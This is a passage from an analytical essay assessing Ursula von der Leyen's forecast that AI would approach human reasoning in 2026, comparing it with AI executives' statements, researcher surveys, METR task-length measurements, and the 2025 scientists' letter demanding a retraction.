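3. If the trend continues, which he says is not certain, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.
4. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on its own successors. Within one to two years, one generation of models might be able to build the next by itself.

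The fourth step matters most for an early date and is the hardest for an outsider to check. Amodei warns in a footnote that writing all of the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job. He also relies on private knowledge more openly than before, mentioning how "the next few months of models are shaping up". For readers outside the company, he cites METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a person about four hours. That is impressive, but a system that fails half the time on four-hour tasks is well short of one that works alone for weeks.

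In October 2024, Machines of Loving Grace gave 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI. In January 2026, Amodei put the chance of powerful AI within one to two years at "decent", and within the next few years at "very strong". He introduced this estimate with "As I wrote in Machines of Loving Grace", as if it were the old one, but one to two years from January 2026 means January 2027 to January 2028. The near end of his range had therefore moved by about a year in fifteen months. This isn't necessarily a failed forecast, because "as early as" allows for delay, and he writes that his confidence in the general direction has grown. But 2026 is now outside his range, which would surprise a reader who had taken it as his prediction, an easy reading of von der Leyen's sentence.

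He also wrote that even if powerful AI comes in one to two years, many of its effects on society may take a few years longer. For example, he expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. By September 2026 he was publicly arguing for slower AI development.

Three weeks after von der Leyen's speech, Altman became more specific. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". This is closer to her claim than anything in *Reflections*, but it came too late to have informed her. In October 2025 he announced two internal goals for OpenAI: an automated AI researcher at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a fully fledged one by March 2028. He said that the company might fail to meet them. These goals describe a more gradual path than AI reaching human reasoning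 in a single year, and the more ambitious one is set for two years after her date.

Huang's five years have not yet run out. His forecast about tests still has until March 2029.

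## The 2050 date and the independent forecasts of 2025

Amodei's essays are a plausible source for von der Leyen's 2026, but they don't explain 2050, the date she said "we" had believed in when the EU negotiated its current budget. The 2050 date is a roughly accurate summary of what AI researchers used to think, but it doesn't compare well with 2026. Researchers gave AI even odds of matching people by about 2050, whereas 2026 was near the early end of what most forecasters thought possible. The surveys behind the older date already contained early dates of that sort.

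### Where 2050 could have come from

No known Commission document from 2018 to 2020 puts human-level AI around 2050. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It describes general AI as "many years away" and adds that, by the consensus of private-sector experts, it "will not be achieved for several decades". If "several" means three, that gives 2048. But the report carries a notice that its findings do not imply a policy position of the Commission, so it is weak evidence of what the Commission as a whole believed.

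The Joint Research Centre took those experts' view from a 2016 report by the US government's National Science and Technology Council, rather than polling them itself. The trade publication Slator, covering what looks like the same report, wrote that the council's subcommittee also thought general AI was decades away. So the nearest thing to an official EU view before 2020 was a second-hand account of what industry believed. The centre also assumed that general AI would involve consciousness, which the surveys of the time did not require.

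The figure of 2050 more likely comes from surveys of researchers, either directly or through the many articles that quoted them. The best candidate is a survey that Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people and 170 replied. They avoided the term "human-level intelligence" because they thought it would put some people off, and asked instead about a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing.

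The median answer for 50% was 2040, but it varied between the four groups in the sample:

- 72 participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 2040.
- 43 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave 2048.
- 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI gave 2050.
- 26 members of the Greek association for AI also gave 2050.

Müller and Bostrom summarised all this as "around 2040-2050". They also mention a smaller 2011 poll by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, in which 35 conference participants gave a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. Anyone who wanted a single round number in about 2019 could easily have settled on 2050.

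The sample was not very good. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only the 29 highly cited authors were leading experts, while the largest group came from a small specialism devoted to building general intelligence. That group also had the highest response rate, at 65% compared with 10% for the Greek association. People who work on general AI may well expect it sooner, so the overall median is probably a bit early for the whole field. The objection doesn't weaken the 2050 figure much, because the highly cited authors were among those who gave it.

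### How much depends on the question

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger survey, run in 2016. The researchers contacted all 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. The survey used a stricter definition, under which "high-level machine intelligence" would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of that within 45 years, or by 2061.

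Part of the difference from Müller and Bostrom comes from the definition, because doing most jobs as well as a typical person is much easier than doing every task better and for less money. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives 2057 as the median for the version of the question closest to the older surveys, whose medians ran from 2035 to 2050. The organisers tightened the definition partly because they feared that earlier respondents had imagined a fairly low level of performance. The two samples also differed, so it isn't possible to say how many of the extra years come from the wording.

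In a second, cleaner test within the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close, but they were 122 years for occupations and 45 for tasks. Answers also varied by where respondents had taken their first degree, with those from Asia expecting high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those from North America in 74. A politician describing what "we" thought in those years can therefore find a respectable source for almost any date from 2040 to well into the next century.

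The survey nearest in time to the budget negotiations gave a later date than von der Leyen's 2050. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed AI and machine-learning researchers in late 2019, when the EU was designing its current budget. In aggregate, they put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. Using this survey would have made von der Leyen's contrast even greater, but its results came out too late to inform anyone in 2020.

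### The date moved, but not to 2026

When the organisers of the 2016 survey repeated it in 2022, the date for even odds had hardly changed, at 2060. In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it dropped to 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, the largest survey of its kind, with 2,778 replies from researchers who had published in six leading venues. It was the latest round available when von der Leyen spoke.

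A drop of 13 years in a little over one year is large and supports her general point that expectations had shifted, but the researchers' forecast was still 21 years later than 2026. Their answers also still depended heavily on wording. When asked about automating all occupations, they gave even odds only by 2116. For high-level machine intelligence, half of the respondents named a year for each probability, and their answers implied 2040. The other half gave a probability for each of several years, and their answers implied 2057.

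Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the same data and moved the date for even odds from 2047 to 2073. He combined the questions about tasks and occupations and took the median respondent, whereas the original analysis averaged everyone's probabilities. He has very little confidence that the median is the better method, so 2073 shouldn't replace 2047. His more useful finding is how far the researchers disagreed. When asked in effect about full automation by 2048, a quarter of them gave it less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

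The 2050 date has reappeared in a newer survey. In April and May 2026, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI scientists, economists, industry figures and others about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 2047.

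If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, its overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The experts' conditional figure for 2065 is 75%, or 60% overall, which puts their even odds in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because medians don't multiply exactly. A year after von der Leyen had described 2050 as what people used to think, a panel of experts still gave that date or a later one for a demanding definition of AGI.

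| Asked in | Survey | What AI must do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | Every or almost every task people can do | – | 2060 |
| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2029 | 2060 |
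| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2027 | 2047 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Nearly all non-physical work, better than most professionals | – | 2050, if before 2100 |

Von der Leyen's old date, 2050, comes from the 50% column, but her new one, 2026, looks much more like an entry in the 10% column. Earlier surveys already included the possibility of arrival by the mid-2020s. Researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and by 2025 in the survey by Grace and colleagues. In the 50% column, the date moved from 2060 in late 2019 to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

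### What probability did the 2023 survey give to 2026?

The survey reports a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, and Adamczewski gives 20% by 2031 for the same curve, an average rise of 2.5 percentage points a year. Extending that rate back one year from 2027 gives about 7.5% for 2026.

Von der Leyen's "we expect" has to mean at least "more likely than not", so above 50%. The surveyed researchers' figure is about a seventh of that. The gap is wider for the question about occupations, where the combined forecast doesn't reach 10% until 2037. In the raw answers that Adamczewski prints, the median respondent gave a 0% chance of automating every occupation within ten years.

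The 7.5% figure is best treated as a minimum for her claim. High-level machine intelligence includes surgery and wiring a house, and the machine must also be cheaper than a person. AI could approach human reasoning long before it did all that. Nobody asked about "approach", and the figure for it could be several times higher.

Some of the survey's questions are closer to reasoning. Counting from 2023, the researchers gave AI even odds of replicating a good machine-learning paper by 2035, researching and writing one by 2042, proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals by 2045, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. All but six of the 39 tasks on the list had at least even odds within ten years. A Commission official could therefore have used this survey to write that researchers expected AI to match people at many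 separate tasks by the early 2030s, and at original research perhaps a decade later. It would have been hard to justify "next year" from the survey on either the human-level reading or the test-performance reading.

### Other evidence on the table in May 2025

The obvious document for a European official to consult was the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit where von der Leyen spoke. Nearly a hundred experts contributed, and 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. Yoshua Bengio, the only academic the Commission later named as a source, chaired the report. It did not endorse a date for human-level AI. It said that experts disagreed about the pace of progress even over the coming months and years, and that advances could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

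A range that wide isn't much use to a speechwriter, and a report that so many people have to agree on tends to give wide ones. The report was also mostly written before OpenAI's o3 results of December 2024, which Bengio covered in a separate note. But "experts disagree, and some expect extremely rapid progress" would have suited a passage about uncertainty well. It was also close to what von der Leyen had said in Paris, when she still used the word "some".

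METR, the organisation whose tests Amodei cites, had the best evidence of fast change. In March 2025 it published a way of measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can do. The method works like this:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take over each.
2. It runs an AI model on the same tasks and records how often the model succeeds.
3. It fits a curve to the results and reads off the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the model's "time horizon".

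Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model measured, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. The best models' time horizon had been a few seconds in 2019 and had doubled about every seven months since, possibly faster in 2024. March 2025 to December 2026 is 21 months, or three doublings, so if the trend continued, the time horizon would reach about six hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day, by the end of the year von der Leyen named.

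At 80% reliability, however, METR's time horizons were only about a fifth as long. The tasks also came with clear instructions and a way to check the result, which much human work lacks. On the test-performance reading of the claim, METR's trend did support expecting a lot from 2026. But it provides very little evidence about whether AI would notice that it had misunderstood a question or been given the wrong job, which the human-level reading would include.

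Forecasting surveys and platforms gave earlier dates than the academic surveys. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between the end of November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The respondents' median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. This definition excludes physical work, so it is closer to "human reasoning". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents, in what its author calls an oversimplification, as junior AI professionals of a kind common in the AI safety community. They are about as bullish as any group outside the AI companies, yet half of them expected this level of AI in 2030 or later.

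Anyone can enter a forecast on public platforms such as Metaculus, which combine the forecasts, usually giving more weight to people with a good record. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the Metaculus forecast for AGI as a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Those figures date from February 2026, nine months after the speech, so they can't show what an official would have seen in May 2025. The post also isn't a very careful source, since its table gives 2040 as the date from the survey of 2,778 researchers when the correct figure is 2047. Platform forecasts are also limited because the forecasters are self-selected, the answer depends on exactly how the question defines AGI, and nobody gets scored on a 2033 question for years.

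### Do experts date milestones too late?

Von der Leyen's best defence against all these surveys is that experts have underestimated how quickly AI would progress. If so, the Commission was right to discount the surveys and listen to people better placed to judge.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites a September 2025 finding that both groups had underestimated progress on three well-known AI benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's 2026 panel made a similar underestimate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos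 model. Most of the increase that the experts had expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, however, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that could be compared. The 2022 and 2023 respondents also gave later dates for machines replacing truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants. Earlier generations were often far too optimistic. According to the US report that Slator covered, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Müller and Bostrom mention that forecasts tend to cluster "in 25 years or so" whenever anyone asks.

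Short-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate, and the AI Futures Project judged that the same forecasters were about right on benchmarks overall but had underestimated revenue. This group also gave 2030 as the date for human-level AI. Their short-range accuracy doesn't necessarily make that forecast more trustworthy, because predicting next year's score on a known test is a different skill from predicting when AI will outdo people at everything.

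On balance, an official in May 2025 had good reason to think that the dates in the academic surveys were too late, and should probably have given more weight to the forecasters who expected earlier dates. That would have moved the central date from the 2040s to around 2030, but not to 2026. The argument that the surveys may be too slow also needs to be made and supported in a document before a President can say "we expect".

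### Who could have checked the sentence

The Commission had at least three bodies that could have helped.

The Scientific Advice Mechanism gives the EU institutions independent evidence and recommendations. A commissioner asks a question, a network of European academies reviews the evidence, and a Group of Chief Scientific Advisors makes recommendations. In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, had already asked for advice on the use of AI in science, according to a report by the Scientific Advice Mechanism. The part on foresight was due by the end of that year, and the advisers organised a workshop for it. ALLEA's *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science* describes the result, which included a proposal for a European institute with its own computing power. The foresight part alone took about five months, which is far too slow for checking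 a line in a speech, but a general question about AI timelines asked in 2024 would have given speechwriters advice to quote in 2025.

The Joint Research Centre is quicker to reach because it is part of the Commission. Besides writing reports like the one from 2018, it has a foresight centre that designed an online tool for Delphi surveys. The European Commission's *About the Online Delphi* describes a Delphi survey as a structured survey of experts on possible long-term developments, used to gather opinions and build consensus. So the Commission had its own tool for finding out what informed people expected of AI. Even without a new survey, someone at the centre could presumably have told a speechwriter within a day that the forecast from the latest large poll was 2047.

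The AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024, is the closest to the technology. Under the EU's AI Act, it supervises the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and its staff include technical specialists who can evaluate them. In May 2025 it was still overseeing the drafting of a code of practice for developers. Its formal powers to demand information from them were not due to start until August 2026, so it could not yet have forced the companies to share the private results behind their confident forecasts. But it could have tested the public models and reported how far they were from human reasoning, at least on the tasks it chose.

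The "professional knowledge" that the Commission cited to the ICCL could have come from the Joint Research Centre or the AI Office, but nothing public shows that anyone consulted either of them, or the independent advisers, about the sentence.

A similar failure seems to have happened with another claim about AI. The EU's research commissioner appeared to cite a study reporting that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more new materials when they used an AI tool. The study, by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attracted a lot of attention when it appeared in late 2024. On 16 May 2025, four days before the budget speech, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research.

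The two claims would have needed different checks. The materials claim had a single source, and after MIT's statement, a search for the paper's title was enough to find the problem. Von der Leyen's forecast had no published source, so a fact-checker would have had to ask the speechwriters for its basis and compare that with the surveys. Both claims made AI sound more powerful than the evidence allowed, and both came from the top of an institution with its own scientists. The research commissioner was particularly well placed to ask for help, because the secretariat of the Scientific Advice Mechanism sits inside the Commission and links the advisers to the commissioner.

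## The researchers' letter and the Commission's defence

On 10 November 2025, nearly six months after the budget speech, 73 scientists and scholars wrote to von der Leyen asking her to retract her statement about human reasoning. They made a good case that she lacked adequate evidence for the forecast. They also called the statement "inaccurate", but they didn't show that the forecast was wrong. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the speech. Von der Leyen appears never to have retracted or corrected the statement.

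### Who signed and what they asked for

The ICCL published the letter, and its signatories included Kris Shrishak, the ICCL fellow to whom the Commission had addressed its list of sources. The signatories describe themselves as experts in AI "and its societal impacts". MLex places them in Europe, the UK and North America. *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, from the digital-policy project CADE, lists their fields as cognitive science, computer science, ethics, psychology and sociology. They included two members of the UN's high-level advisory body on AI, according to Euractiv, as quoted in saubeidl's *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*. The letter stayed open for other academics to sign, and by 14 November L'Indipendente put the total above 200, nearly triple the number four days earlier.

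A forum post, *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission to retract AI hype statement*, which appears to copy the ICCL's announcement, lists three requests. Von der Leyen should:

- retract the statement
- diligently evaluate companies' marketing claims about AI
- seek impartial scientific evidence in future

Only the first request concerns the speech. The Commission could have agreed to the other two without admitting a mistake, and both requests would be sensible even if AI did approach human reasoning in 2026. The third would not have needed a new institution, since the Commission already had its own scientists and independent advisers.

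In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage republished, commenters argued about whether the signatories were the right people to judge. One, lysace, listed five of them, including an assistant professor of sustainability and a professor of English language and literature, and admitted to cherry-picking. Another, Lapra, replied with fifteen more, most of whom work in AI, computer science or computational cognitive science.

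The relevant expertise depends on which part of the claim is in dispute. Computer scientists are best placed to say what AI systems can do, and cognitive scientists to say what human reasoning involves. How fast AI is catching up with human reasoning is a forecasting question, and nobody on either commenter's list has a job title in forecasting. But much of the letter is about whether the Commission checked its sources, which a historian is qualified to judge.

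### The letter's argument

The central paragraphs, which peberanek reposted, contain an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Von der Leyen based her statement on remarks by Amodei, Huang and Altman.
2. Profit and ideology drive those remarks.
3. The remarks are therefore marketing, and not "empirical evidence and formal proof".
4. A Commission President who repeats marketing without independent verification undermines Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge.
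5. Baseless AI hype also contributes to a speculative bubble.

The first premise omits Yoshua Bengio, the only academic among the named sources, but including him adds little support for the 2026 date. In 2023 he estimated that superhuman AI was five to twenty years away, which means 2028 at the earliest, though he may have shortened that estimate by 2025.

The second premise combines two motives, profit and ideology. Someone who makes a forecast purely for profit would make it whether or not he believed it, so it is no evidence of what he knows, whereas someone driven by ideology believes what he says. He may be badly biased, but he is at least giving his own reading of the evidence. Amodei's long essays, with their definitions and hedges, look more like the second case, though his company also profits from them.

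Mathematicians have since made the complaint about profit more precise. The Leiden Declaration of 2026, which Mind Matters quotes, describes "a strong commercial incentive… to overstate the capabilities of their products" and objects that publicity for AI treats success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who co-wrote the declaration, told the news agency AFP that the main laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment. On this account, a company can mislead people without saying anything false, by letting a real result on one kind of problem be taken as a sign of general reasoning. Von der Leyen's phrase "human reasoning" invites that confusion.

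### When an interested party's forecast counts as evidence

The step from the second premise to the third is too quick. Having a stake in the matter lowers the weight of someone's testimony but doesn't make it false. A man selling a car may be telling the truth when he says the engine is new, and he is the person most likely to know.

How much his word is worth depends on what he would have said if it weren't true. Probability theory makes this exact:

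odds after the statement = odds before × (chance he says it if it is true ÷ chance he says it if it is false)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AI will approach human reasoning in 2026, and an executive then announces that it will. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the rule works.

| Chance he says it if true | Chance he says it if false | Ratio | Official's new probability |
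|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |

The top row is marketing in the letter's sense. The executive would make the same forecast whether or not it was right, so it gives the official no reason to raise or lower her estimate. "We expect" must mean a probability above 50%, and to reach that she needs a ratio above 4. The executive would therefore have to be someone who would seldom make the forecast if it were wrong.

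The three executives' statements were weaker evidence than three independent statements would have been. Amodei, Altman and Huang followed the same research and all depended on continued enthusiasm for AI, so whatever biased one of them probably biased the others. If the statements had been independent, each with a ratio of 1.5, together they would have raised the official's estimate to about 46%. Only Amodei had named 2026.

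The executives' knowledge of unreleased models would raise the ratio. The signatories could answer that a public body shouldn't rely on results it hasn't seen, and that the executives' financial interests mostly favour optimism. Averaging many forecasts cancels out some random errors, but it doesn't remove a shared bias towards optimism among people who all gain from it.

A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. The executives' call for a slowdown, which von der Leyen cited in September 2026, appears to qualify because a slowdown would reduce their companies' revenue. That makes their warning better evidence than a boast. But a leading company may gain if new rules hold back its rivals, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its capabilities.

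Some critics were also unhappy with this use of the executives' views. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that she was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's "pace the frontier" rhetoric "being copied almost wholesale". Combs had reported in November 2025 that groups like the ICCL accused technology executives of spreading fear to set countries against one another. Anyone who discounts both the executives' promises and their warnings must think they would make both regardless of the facts. That is possible, but it needs an argument about each kind of statement, and pointing to their companies' share prices supplies only part of one.

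The same rule applies to the signatories. Lapra said that the AI specialists on his list stood to benefit directly from AI hype, presumably because excitement brings students and grants. If so, they spoke against their own interest, which adds weight to what they said. Lysace, on the other side, quoted the web pages of two signatories, one committed to "decolonisation" of the cognitive and computational sciences and the other to dismantling "power asymmetries". If ideology is a reason to discount Amodei's forecast, these commitments are a reason to discount the letter a little, though neither discount shows who was right.

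### Forecasters with no company to promote

People outside the companies also expected rapid progress. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous researchers in the field, left Google in 2023 and that year guessed that AI would overtake human intelligence in five to twenty years, though he stressed how unsure he was. In October 2025, a few weeks before the scientists' letter, he signed a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence, according to Combs. His signature suggests that he didn't think superintelligence was centuries away. Many of the independent forecasters in the surveys expected AI to outperform people at every mental task by about 2030.

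The letter goes too far in calling AI hype "baseless" if that includes the view that AI was advancing quickly towards human abilities. People with good credentials and no financial stake in AI held that view, and they had evidence such as the steady growth in the length of tasks that AI could complete.

The signatories could answer that hardly any of these people thought 2026 was the likely year. Hinton's range, like Bengio's, began in 2028. The letter's case is strongest here, because the support from disinterested researchers does not extend to the 2026 date, the most surprising part of the claim.

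A weaker answer is that independent researchers aren't really independent. Many have worked for the companies or take money from them, and all of them gain prestige when their field looks important. This objection has some merit, but taken very far it would leave nobody whose opinion could count, and it would rule out most of the AI researchers who signed the letter.

### Credibility and the bubble

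The fourth premise is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on how AI develops. Even if the forecast came true, the Commission would have repeated it without checking, and people who rely on the Commission for information would have been correctly informed only by luck.

The researchers add that such statements make it harder for Commission staff to evaluate what AI suppliers tell them, while the Commission has to regulate those suppliers. CADE mentions that the Commission also buys AI systems. An official who reported that a product can't reason reliably would be contradicting the President and might soften the report, but nobody has produced an example of this. Believing that AI is very capable could equally make a regulator stricter. Combs points out that in 2023 von der Leyen called for companies to adopt a code of conduct "as soon as possible".

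The premise about the bubble is much weaker. Investors were already putting enormous sums into AI and could hear Altman and Amodei directly, so they had little need of a sentence from a speech about the EU budget. The researchers claim only that hype in general contributes to the bubble, which shows little about the harm done by this particular statement. They also state as plain fact that the market is a bubble, which amounts to forecasting that prices will fall, in the same paragraph in which they criticise von der Leyen for an unsupported forecast.

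The ICCL's announcement also argued that people already suffer discrimination, invasions of privacy and other harms from AI, and that von der Leyen was promoting AI companies instead of dealing with those harms. A columnist at TechCentral.ie agreed that this "sounds about right", after scoffing "Superintelligent AI? Really?", though von der Leyen hadn't predicted superintelligence. The argument about present harms would be just as good if her forecast were correct, so it isn't evidence against the forecast, though it may be a reason not to spend a speech on it.

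### Inaccurate or only unsupported?

The letter objects to an "unscientific and inaccurate statement that AI is nearing human reasoning". The charge that the statement is unscientific concerns how von der Leyen arrived at it, and the evidence for this charge is good. The letter gives much less evidence that the statement is inaccurate.

One problem is that "AI is nearing human reasoning" describes the present, while von der Leyen had said what she expected to happen in 2026. In November 2025, her forecast could be careless or overconfident, but it could not yet have failed. It could already be inaccurate only if she had misreported what informed people expected or if what she predicted was impossible. The surveys do show that she was wrong if her statement is read as a report of those expectations.

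According to CADE's summary of the letter, no empirical data support predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. This is slightly too strong, because METR's time horizons were empirical data and gave some support to von der Leyen's claim if it is read as being about test performance. Even if there were no such data, her claim would be unsupported but could still be true.

One Hacker News commenter, ants_everywhere, complained that the letter made no positive claims beyond its attack on the executives' motives, and added that AI had already approached or passed human reasoning on many tasks. This is the test-performance reading of von der Leyen's claim, and it was a respectable position by late 2025. Another commenter, whizzter, replied that the letter lists research papers, including one that argues that the knowledge stored in language models leads people to overestimate what the models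 can do. That is a reason to distrust impressive answers from a chatbot, but it isn't evidence about what the next year's models will be able to do.

The signatories' best answer is that they didn't have to prove von der Leyen wrong, because anyone who makes a surprising forecast should support it or withdraw it. Researchers likewise withdraw a paper when its data turn out to be unreliable, even if its conclusion might still be true. This is a good argument for a retraction, but the signatories didn't need the word "inaccurate" to make it. Using that word also meant that critics could dismiss the whole letter as a failed forecast if AI did approach human reasoning in 2026.

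"Formal proof" is a strange standard for von der Leyen to meet, because nobody can formally prove that a technology will arrive in a given year. The phrase makes more sense given that some of the letter's signatories believed they had a proof of the opposite.

### The proof that learning cannot get there

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that nobody can feasibly create human-like cognition by training a system on data. At least three of the six authors, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and Ronald de Haan, signed the letter. Their argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. It runs roughly as follows:

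1. Give an engineer ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them, and she can use any learning method.
2. Set her a modest goal. She must find a program, no larger than some fixed size, that behaves as a person might in a new situation noticeably more often than random guessing would.
3. Suppose she had a method that always did this in a reasonable time, meaning a time that doesn't explode as situations become more complex.
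4. The same method would then solve a problem from a class called NP-hard. Computer scientists widely believe, though they haven't proved it, that no efficient method exists for problems in this class.
5. So, if they are right, she has no such method. Real engineers have worse data and a harder goal, so they can't have one either.

The second step can be written as a formula. If *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the set of those that a person might show in *s*, the program *A* has to satisfy

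Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + ε

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε is the small margin by which the program must beat it. The paper concludes that any systems companies build in the near future are at best "decoys", which look like human cognition but are not.

Michael Guerzhoy argued the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof establishes that no efficient method can learn every possible pattern of behaviour. But an engineer's system has to learn only the human pattern, which may have structure that makes it much easier to learn than the worst case. Planning the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard in general, yet delivery firms routinely find good routes. According to Guerzhoy, repairing the proof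 would require defining "human-like" behaviour precisely and allowing for the fact that each learning system is built to pick up some patterns more readily than others.

A defender of the theorem could reply that the engineers should have to say what this helpful structure is. That is a fair challenge, but the lack of an answer leaves the question open and doesn't prove impossibility.

Even a sound version of the theorem would be an awkward objection to von der Leyen's claim, because it has no dates in it. If it rules out human-like AI through learning in 2026, it also rules it out in 2050, and the older forecast she mentioned was as mistaken as the new one. The theorem also has very little bearing on the test-performance reading of her claim, because a system can match skilled people on many well-defined problems without behaving like a person in general. The case against her sources doesn't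 depend on the theorem, so someone could reasonably sign the letter without knowing about it.

### The Commission's defence

The spokesperson denied that the Commission was predicting human-level AI, pointed to older forecasts, and told RTÉ that responsible planning "is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios".

The denial is narrowly true, since von der Leyen had said only that AI would "approach" human reasoning. saubeidl's extract from Euractiv has her suggesting that AI would soon "reach parity with human intelligence", which the Commission was entitled to correct. But the scientists' letter quotes her sentence accurately, including the word "approach", so denying that she predicted human-level AI doesn't answer it.

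The Commission adopted the faster-progress reading by pointing to older forecasts. The speech gives this reading some support. Shortly before the AI passage, von der Leyen said that "the change in technologies is faster than ever", and she plainly compared 2050 with 2026 to illustrate this. But the reading explains only why she made the comparison and leaves out what she said. Suppose a transport minister announces, "We thought the bridge would open in 2050. Now we expect this to happen already next year." She may well mean to show how much faster construction has become. If a journalist then asks whether the bridge will open next year, she can't answer that she was only talking about the pace of construction.

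Her grammar also supports this conclusion, because "this" in "now we expect this to happen" can only refer to AI approaching human reasoning. Her purpose may have been to show that AI was progressing faster than expected, but she still forecast that it would approach human reasoning by 2026.

Preparing for scenarios is a good principle and fits the rest of the passage, where she said that "we simply do not know what we will be facing next". But planning with scenarios means describing more than one. She could have said that AI might approach human reasoning within a year or two, or take decades, and that the budget had to work in both cases. Instead, she replaced one date with another, which is a weaker argument for a flexible budget than the spokesperson's principle.

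The defence also fits poorly with the Commission's answer to the ICCL, which named people who had forecast very capable AI. If officials had understood the sentence as a remark about older forecasts, they would more naturally have sent those forecasts and some newer ones from the same surveys. The shift between them would have supported the faster-progress reading quite well. Whoever handled the request may not have thought about it in those terms, or the spokesperson may never have seen the reply.

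Soon after the speech, and well before the Commission defended it, a commenter on an online forum made a similar argument. The commenter thought "approaching" human level was a reasonable description, and read von der Leyen as moving towards earlier dates in general because of what experts said, not as making her own prediction. This is more persuasive than the spokesperson's version because it preserves the change of mind that her two sentences describe. Politicians do pick up shifts in expert opinion and express them with rounder, bolder figures than any expert would use.

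But someone who revises their views to reflect expert opinion should end up close to the experts, and 2026 was early even for the more bullish forecasters. The charitable reading explains why von der Leyen mentioned AI, and it probably describes her state of mind fairly well, but it doesn't explain why she chose 2026.

### No retraction

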